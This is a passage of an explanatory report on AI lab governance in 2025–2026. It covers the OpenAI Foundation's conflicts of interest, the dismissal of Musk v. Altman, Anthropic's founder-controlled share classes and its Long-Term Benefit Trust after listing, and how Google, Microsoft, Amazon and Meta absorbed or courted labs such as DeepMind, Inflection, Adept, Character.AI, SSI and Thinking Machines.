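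OpenAI's nonprofit and business already shared a single board before 2025, but the directors then owed their duty to the mission. Most of them now also have a second duty that includes shareholders' returns. The settlement's remedy is annual training on both sets of duties, which the for-profit company's chief compliance officer provides with help from outside lawyers.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She shares the worry about directors who serve on both boards, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In 2025, Not For Private Gain similarly called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound,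 since both prefer the settlement to the December 2024 plan. The critics are comparing it with what OpenAI promised in 2019.

The overlap probably weakens the power to replace directors more than it weakens the safety committee. Kolter, who chairs the committee, has no duty to shareholders and can cite a written rule that safety decisions must ignore profit. But when OpenAI reorganized the committee in September 2024, its other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all later joined the company's board. Unless the membership has changed, they could outvote him. Adding Christiano and a few full-time staff to the committee would help more than another round of training.

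### A charity with $167 billion

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion in assets. That made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity in the company, and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, presumably the warrant.

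The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned its shares for only two months and could not easily sell stock in a private company.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since picked up. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and by December it had approved about that much in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. As a public charity, it is exempt from the rule that private foundations generally distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which on its $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to medical research and to protecting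 society from AI's risks, but gave no timetable.

Taylor argued that the Foundation's wealth ties the mission to the business, because a more successful OpenAI means more money for good causes. But this also gives the Foundation a reason to want fast growth, since nearly all of its wealth is in one company and stopping a profitable model would shrink its grant budget. The warrant strengthens that incentive because it pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Even Kolter and Christiano, who have no duty to the company's shareholders, oversee a charity that is worth the most when OpenAI moves quickly.

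Selling shares would reduce this conflict and pay for grants. The Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still appoint the company's directors through its Class N stock. But each sale would make it easier for other shareholders to remove those directors. If the Foundation casts 26% of the votes against removal, about 90% of the remaining votes must favor it. If the Foundation cast only 10%, that threshold would fall to 74%.

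### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit he had funded into a commercial business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to charity rather than to him, remove Altman from the board, and unwind the for-profit structure.

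OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. It said he sued because he had failed to get control of it and now owned a competitor. The Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that during the trial Brockman valued his stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

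Musk had three years to sue, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. He therefore needed to show that he had neither known nor had good reason to know of the alleged wrongs before August 2021. OpenAI had already publicly announced its capped-profit partnership and taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

Because Musk's claim was late, nobody ruled on the central question of whether his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and whether the two men had broken it. The verdict was about Musk's timing, although it is often described as a vindication of OpenAI's structure.

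Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have known was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

The dismissal left OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general as the main legal protection for its mission. The attorneys general can enforce the settlement in court, and neither side can end the California agreement without the other's consent. In September 2026, Bonta's office announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

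### What a stock market listing would change

The verdict also removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for a listing that June, without deciding on a date, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Later reports suggested a listing in 2027 or sooner. An analyst told the Associated Press that OpenAI had few other sources for the money it needs.

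A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new investors would buy ordinary shares and the Foundation would keep its Class N stock unless it agreed to give it up. But the listing would bring in many more shareholders who never accepted anything like the purple box. The safety committee's contract is not public, so Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would also survive a listing.

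The danger is that underwriters or large investors will ask for weaker Class N rights as a condition of buying. The Foundation could refuse, and California would have three weeks to object if the Foundation agreed. But the company would be making the request, and nine of the 11 people deciding for the Foundation would also be company directors.

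## Does founder control protect a lab's purpose? Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, while OpenAI is still considering a listing. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares. Buyers got a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in running it. The seven co-founders control most shareholder votes, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors.

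The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The company then asked its shareholders to approve a plan for its founders to have them. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared the plan to the arrangement at Palantir, a data company whose three founders can keep almost half of the votes after selling most of their shares.

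### Five classes of stock

Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the same five classes of common stock as the October prospectus. According to Zinner, the final prospectus kept the division of power between the founders and the trust.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
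| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | None |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own together (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

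The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the other three directors. The trust has separate power over its four seats, so the founders cannot use their 50.1% to fill them.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund has no power over the company.

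### How the founders' share works

Suppose shareholders have 1,000 votes in all. The Founder LLC has 501 of them through its single Class F share, and the holders of Class A shares have the other 499, so the founders win even if every Class A vote goes against them. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't change this, because it only divides the same 499 votes among more shares.

The real margin would be larger because the co-founders own Class A shares. Lichtenberg reported that each holds about 240 million. Together, the seven hold about 1.68 billion, more than investors bought in the public offering.

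According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote the Class F share. While all seven remain, four are enough, so Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two of the other five to agree with them. As founders leave, the number needed falls to three out of five and then two out of three, so two people could one day cast most of the company's votes.

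If the founders cannot form a majority, the LLC's 501 votes from the Class F share split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, 60% of the LLC's votes do too, and the proposal passes with 600 of the 1,000 votes.

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders can sell or donate their stock without causing it to lapse. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote. At the offer price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and 2% of that was about $400 million.

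Ordinary shareholders will elect three directors after the Class F share lapses, but they will not be able to replace them all quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. Companies have long used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer may need to win several annual elections.

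### The trust and its trustees

The LTBT began in 2023 with five trustees and a plan to increase its power over the board in stages. One of them, Paul Christiano, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original group. The other trustees at the time of the listing were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant.

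The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Investors and founders therefore have no direct vote on who becomes a trustee and no ordinary way to replace one who does the job badly.

Popular AI notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can stop company decisions. In most cases it would have to do this by persuading or replacing directors.

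To intervene in time, the trustees need to know what the company plans to do. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to warn the trust about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could not use a warning to block an action, but it gave them a chance to talk to their directors before the board acted.

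### The empty seat on the board

The trust gained the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors in February 2026, but when the company filed its prospectus in late October, the trust's choices had outnumbered the other directors for only about a month. The trust filled its fourth seat in April with Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis. In May another of its choices, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned, and his seat was still empty at the time of the filing.

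The three remaining directors chosen by the trust were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the pre-listing charter, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, normally broke tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. The vacancy cost the trust's directors their majority and meant that he would probably win if the board split along these lines.

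The trust could have ended this by appointing someone, as loops urged. A careful search takes time, and a director of Anthropic needs to be free of business conflicts that are hard to avoid in the technology industry. But five months is a long time for a body whose main power is appointing directors.

### The employees' vote

The trust cannot freely fill all four of its own seats. One is a "designated" seat, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for that seat and send the decision to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

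Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent of management, but Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to appoint her, according to KSL.

This arrangement probably explains why Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders can fill three of the seven seats, and the trust can freely fill another three. If the designated director sides with the founders and the employees block the trust from removing that director, the founders' side has four of the seven votes.

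The power to reject a candidate is weaker than the power to choose the director, because the trust still proposes candidates and a rejection does not by itself put the founders' preferred person on the board. But if a director already agrees with the founders, they only need enough support among staff to protect that director.

### Who can change the trust?

The rules for changing or abolishing the trust, as opposed to outvoting its directors, are in Anthropic's charter, which creates the Class T share, and in the trust agreement, which governs the trustees.

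The "kill switch" let large enough majorities of shareholders override the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic described it as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, later quoted possible figures from an older charter. One route required 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own. The other required support from the founders' shares, at least half of the Series A preferred stock and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. According to the post, it is uncertain whether these were the majorities Anthropic had described, and the failsafe may be in the trust agreement instead.

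The charter had changed by October 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to the position after the listing. The preferred-stock route cannot work as written, because Anthropic now has only common stock. If the trust agreement still had an 85% rule that counted the new general votes, the founders could veto ending the trust. In the example with 1,000 votes, ending the trust would take 850, and ordinary shareholders have only 499. To end it themselves, the founders would need 349 of those 499 votes, or about 70%, including the votes of their own Class A shares.

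Mowshowitz's conclusion can be right even without such a rule, because the founders and employees can prevail in the boardroom while the trust still exists. The public documents do not make clear whether any group can still abolish the trust without its consent, or whether the Class F share would count toward the required majority.

Anthropic's prospectus and charter are public, including the pre-listing version of the charter, but in early October the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were not. loops pointed out that the voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way, and thought the listing might lead Anthropic to publish both agreements. The trust itself is not required to make public filings.

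Anthropic's prospectus at least covers what would happen if the trust's Class T share, which has no expiration date, ceased to exist or passed to someone who does not support the company's mission. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. They would have the same broad discretion as the directors of any other PBC.

### If investors want a faster release

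Suppose Anthropic delays a model for six months of safety work and its share price falls by a third. Every outside holder of Class A shares wants the model released immediately. They propose a resolution and lose, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes before counting their ordinary shares. Even if such a resolution passed, it would normally be advisory, and the board could ignore it.

Electing different directors would not work either. If the founders disagreed among themselves and could not direct the Class F share, investors might win all three seats filled by the general vote, but the trust's four directors could still outvote those three.

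The investors therefore lose if the board remains in charge of the decision and either the founders or the trust's directors stand firm. They could still sell their shares or sue over how the company balances profit and purpose. A lower share price would make employees' stock less valuable and new funding more expensive. Management might release the model early for those reasons, and the special shares would not prevent it.

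The outcome is less clear if the founders want the faster release and the trustees object. The trust cannot order a delay, and a release decision may never reach its directors.

### If the trustees want a new chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, but the board can. If all seven seats are full and all four of the trust's directors agree, they can outvote the other three and remove him.

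With one seat vacant, a 3–3 vote to dismiss Amodei would normally fail, so he would stay in office even though his obvious conflict of interest would probably prevent him from using the old rule to break the tie. To remove him, the trustees would need to fill the empty seat first or persuade Razavi.

They might also find that their own directors disagree with them. They can replace three of the four without asking anyone. If the fourth, the designated director, supports Amodei, the nominating committee can ask employees to decide whether that director stays, and a workforce loyal to Amodei could choose to keep the director.

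OpenAI's employees had no such vote in November 2023 and had to threaten to resign. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role, which could settle a dispute without wrecking the company. The trustees would therefore be wise to explain their decisions to employees early, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

The trustees win if either the designated director or the employees agree with them. Otherwise, the founders probably win. Dismissing Amodei would not remove him from the board, because the founders' votes decide his seat and the other founders could keep him there. The Founder LLC's rules would determine whether he also kept his place in it after leaving his job.

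Nor would the trustees' legal victory settle whether Anthropic's researchers stayed.

### If the founders want to end the trust

The founders cannot end the trust alone by amending the charter. They can easily win a general shareholder vote, but the board has to propose the amendment first, and the trust's directors could refuse. Delaware law also usually gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

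They would have a better chance if the designated director joined them, because four directors could approve a merger between Anthropic and a shell company, with a new charter that leaves out the trust. Delaware courts have sometimes let companies use mergers to remove a class's rights without its consent when the charter did not clearly forbid it. Anthropic's lawyers know about this problem, and the wording of the charter would probably decide the case.

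A surviving failsafe in the trust agreement might be simpler. Under the hypothetical 85% rule, the founders would have to win over most ordinary shareholders. Some might support them because they want fewer limits on profit, while others might prefer to keep one of the few checks on the founders.

Under the rules that have been made public, the trust should survive a direct attempt by the founders to abolish it, though its position against them is less secure than theirs against investors. The founders have little reason to try while they can work with the trust's directors or outvote them with the employees' help.

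### Protection from investors, or from everyone?

In its prospectus, quoted by KSL, Anthropic defends the founders' votes by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." They understand the technology, and its risks were part of why they started the company. Without the Class F share, they would have only their ordinary stock, about 9% of the company. Large funds could then elect three directors who cared mainly about the share price, and those directors could press the others at every meeting.

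The founders' control also means that a bidder cannot buy the company just by winning over public shareholders; it would have to persuade the founders and a majority of the board too. Even if the trustees became careless or gave in to pressure, the founders could stop a sale that required a shareholder vote.

In November, 11 days after trading began, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. The decision fits this defense of founder control, since the founders did not have to worry that angry shareholders would vote them out. The share price rose, however, so the decision does not show what they would do if investors punished them.

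The trust could already block much of what investors might want. With four directors, it could stop a sale, or a proposal to drop the company's PBC status, from reaching shareholders. The Class F share therefore adds less protection against investors than its 50.1% suggests, and it has a larger effect on who can check the founders.

Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Razavi, and common shareholders elected the two Amodeis. The founders' votes now decide all three seats. An investor's representative may care too much about profit, but can also ask awkward questions about a failing project or a chief executive's conduct. Razavi may still ask such questions, though she now needs the founders' support to keep her seat.

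The founders can also stop the trust from strengthening the company's commitments. If the trust's four directors proposed a charter amendment requiring an outside evaluator's approval before every major release, the founders could vote it down with their single share. This would preserve their freedom to decide what the mission requires, but it might not protect the mission.

Google's history is a reason to be cautious about relying on founder control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept control through supervoting shares when the company went public in 2004, and they included the motto "Don't be evil" in the prospectus. ABC News notes that the motto was not legally binding and that critics have accused Google of abandoning it. The founders had enough votes throughout to put principle ahead of profit even if shareholders objected, but their control did not oblige them to do so.

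Anthropic's founders are bound by somewhat more than a motto, since the company's purpose is in its charter and the trust can replace most of the board. Their pledge to give away most of their wealth may also weaken their profit motive, though a more valuable Anthropic would give them more money for the causes they support. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She suggested that competition from less restricted Chinese models might lead American labs to reconsider their safeguards.

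### Is the trust powerless?

Critics doubted the trust long before the founders had their special share. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the terms for doing so. Outsiders could not tell whether the trust had real authority or would last only as long as large investors tolerated it.

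The trust now has some power. It has chosen several directors, and investors can no longer win a general vote against the founders. Two of the directors it chose, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, where they can question management about dangerous models. This gives the trust more direct influence than an occasional vote on a chief executive.

But Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy still applied in October 2026, when loops was also asking for the trust agreement. There is also no public example of the trust removing a director or of its directors defeating management on a safety question. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, or they may have agreed with the founders about everything important, in which case nobody knows what would happen if they disagreed.

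Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office at the listing are weaker in AI safety than in the other fields, since none made their name in AI safety research. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees might be very good at spotting a dishonest executive or a reckless contract, but might depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

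The trust will probably gain power as the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, nobody will have a guaranteed majority of the general vote, but the trust will still choose four directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Any three founders can delay the lapse by staying in the LLC.

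## Why some labs stay independent and others are absorbed

Anthropic's founders and trustees could probably turn away a buyer, but nobody has made them an offer. Several other labs have received offers and had to decide whether to stay independent of a parent company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of three more labs without buying the companies, and in 2025 Meta tried and failed to buy two others.

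### DeepMind under Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Its researchers were expensive, and it had almost nothing to sell. Facebook showed interest, but Google bought the company in January 2014. Smith, in Sifted, puts the price at $400 million, but other reports put it as high as $650 million.

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, which agreed. Google never published the board's membership, and no public record shows that the board changed anything Google did. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the board met at SpaceX in 2015, and Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, concluded that it was a sham. He helped found OpenAI that December.

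DeepMind's managers then spent years trying to regain the independence the lab had given up in its sale to Google. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like those of nonprofits (Singh, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, 2021). They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build (Fudzilla, *Google calls off Deepmind talks*, 2021). Google ended the talks in April 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported the next month (*Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, nearly the opposite of what the founders had wanted in 2014.

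Google did not have to give a reason for keeping control of DeepMind. Fudzilla presumed that it wanted to control a technology its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called the key to its future. DeepMind was also expensive for Google. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt, more than twice the highest reported price Google paid for it.

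The timing of DeepMind's two negotiations probably mattered more than the merits of the proposals. In 2014 two rich companies wanted to buy DeepMind, and its founders could refuse both. By 2021 Google owned all the shares, the code and the computers, so DeepMind's managers could only resign or ask again.

DeepMind's founders got a lot in exchange for their independence. The lab had Google's money and hardware and, for about nine years, the freedom to do research with no obvious commercial use. Its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and co-founder Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is hard to see who else would have paid for that work in the 2010s. Even OpenAI, which had some famous donors, could not raise enough to stay a pure nonprofit.

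DeepMind's freedom within Google was a management policy that Google could change at any time. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Hassabis ran the combined Google DeepMind, which gave him more people and compute than he had ever had, as well as responsibility for Google's Gemini models. DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

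Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, and became the unit's chairman and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from London to California. Officially, Hassabis wanted to spend his time on AGI strategy and science. But Google's next flagship model was months late, and Gemini's co-lead Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI.

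The same day, Google also announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research. Nolan reports that Dean wanted the freedom to make decisions that might not be in a public company's purely financial interests. DeepMind's managers had wanted much the same freedom, which Dean got by leaving. But Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its compute, so Alphabet's financial interests may still constrain the new lab.

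### How a license-and-hire deal works

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi. In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others at a valuation of $4 billion. Less than nine months later, most of its staff worked for Microsoft.

In March 2024, Microsoft paid Inflection a reported $620 million for a nonexclusive license to its models, so Inflection could keep using them and license them to others. Microsoft reportedly paid another $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring of its staff. It then offered jobs to Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the company's 70 or so employees. In an ordinary acquisition, Microsoft would instead have bought Inflection's shares and taken on its debts and legal risks.

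Inflection used the fee to pay its investors. The Information reported that they would get back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so the fee alone could not have covered this. The rest presumably came from unspent cash, or the figures included the value of shares the investors kept.

Inflection was left with a license to its own past work, a new chief executive and few of the people who had built its models. It stopped competing for consumers and began selling software to businesses. It was still legally a separate public benefit corporation, but that status had not prevented any of this, because a charter does not stop employees from leaving and the directors could reasonably decide that paying back investors was better than running out of money.

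Four months before its deal with Inflection, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff, which might have left OpenAI's investors with nothing. In the later deal, Microsoft paid Inflection's investors, which gave them a reason not to object.

Amazon made a similar deal that June with Adept, a lab that had raised about $415 million to build AI agents that operate office software. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million for a license and hired the chief executive, David Luan, the other remaining co-founders and about two-thirds of the staff. Adept said its original plan would have forced it to spend much of its attention raising money for its models. This is unusually direct evidence that Adept lost its independence because of the cost of frontier training, more than any dispute over control.

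### Why regulators may not review these deals

American law requires companies to notify the government and wait before buying voting shares or assets above a certain value, which was $119.5 million in 2024. An exclusive license usually counts as buying an asset, because the seller can no longer use the licensed technology. A nonexclusive license usually does not, and neither does hiring people. A company can therefore spend $650 million on a nonexclusive license to a lab's technology and on hiring its staff without filing anything.

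The government can challenge an anticompetitive acquisition whether or not anyone had to report it, so an unreported deal can still be illegal. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly looked into both the Inflection and the Adept deals. But an agency that learns of a deal from the news has to investigate after the staff have changed employers, and no court can order researchers to return to their old jobs.

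In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the license, amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's cartel office also considered the arrangement a merger, but had no jurisdiction because Inflection did so little business there.

These decisions suggest that regulators could object to a larger deal, at least in Europe. They also show one way merger law can fail to protect young labs. Regulators assess how much competition a lab provides today, and a two-year-old lab with a million users provides very little, even if it might have become important later.

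### Character.AI after its founders left

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters. It raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a nonexclusive license and rehired both founders, along with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 staff. The payment bought out the investors at about two and a half times the 2023 valuation.

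After its deal with Google, Character.AI kept its name and users but largely stopped training its own large models and built on models developed by others. Families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. Some suits also named Google, even though it had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired some of its staff rather than buying the company. In late 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the suits.

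Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its chief executive cited "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But in court filings, the company conceded that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

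In the auction that ended in early December, a newly created company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI had tried to keep the backer secret until a judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Bidding opened at $10 million, and the winning bid was worth more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate license to some of Character.AI's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

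The two bids total just over $52 million, about 2% of what Google had reportedly paid two years earlier. Neither sale is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to the sale because the data include children's private conversations. The company replies that the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18.

Google's deal weakened Character.AI by removing the people best able to make its models cheaper to run and by paying out investors who might otherwise have put in more money. But the deal alone may not explain the company's decline. The lawsuits and high costs would have existed without it, and the founders may have left because they saw these problems coming. Shazeer, who joined Google through the deal and co-led Gemini, later moved to OpenAI.

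### Labs that lost leaders and stayed separate

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was firmly under its founder's legal control but short of money. The founder, Emad Mostaque, said he held a majority of the votes. In early 2024 the company reportedly took in less than $5 million in a quarter, lost more than $30 million, and owed nearly $100 million to its cloud providers and others. Several of the researchers who had created Stable Diffusion left. Mostaque resigned that March after one of his main investors pressed him to go.

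Mostaque's voting power did not help Stability pay for cloud computing. New investors, including Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, put in about $80 million in June 2024, and suppliers reportedly forgave most of the old debt. Parker became chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual effects company, became chief executive. By late 2025 Stability was making image and music tools with partners such as Warner Music and the games company Electronic Arts. It survived and remained a separate company, but it mostly dropped Mostaque's plan to build open AI models for everyone when he left.

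Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. It planned to build only a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing before then. SSI raised $1 billion within months, when it had 10 employees, and was valued at $32 billion by April 2025, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Meta tried to buy SSI that year. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired Gross, SSI's chief executive. Sutskever then took over that role.

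This looks like the beginning of a license-and-hire deal, but only one person left. SSI had plenty of cash and no customers to lose, and the researcher its investors were backing had stayed. In July 2026 Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's secret research. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects ten times as much compute within a year. The companies did not disclose the amount invested, but 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, reports that it was $5 billion.

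Adding that $5 billion to earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion makes $8 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Globes also reported in August that SSI might soon reveal a product. If SSI starts selling one, it will have stayed independent but changed the plan that made it unusual.

Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab lost many more people. Murati founded it in February 2025, after leaving OpenAI, and raised $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion. She reportedly has more voting power on its board than all the other directors combined. Meta asked about buying the company. After she declined, Meta approached more than a dozen of her staff, and her co-founder Andrew Tulloch joined it that October. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, and Lilian Weng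 followed in July after months of serious illness (Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). About a third of the team has left, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

Thinking Machines Lab has kept going. It released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and let anyone download it (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). In September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). At a $40 billion valuation, the new investors would get 11% to 13% of the company, with about half of that going to Nvidia, and Murati would keep her voting power.

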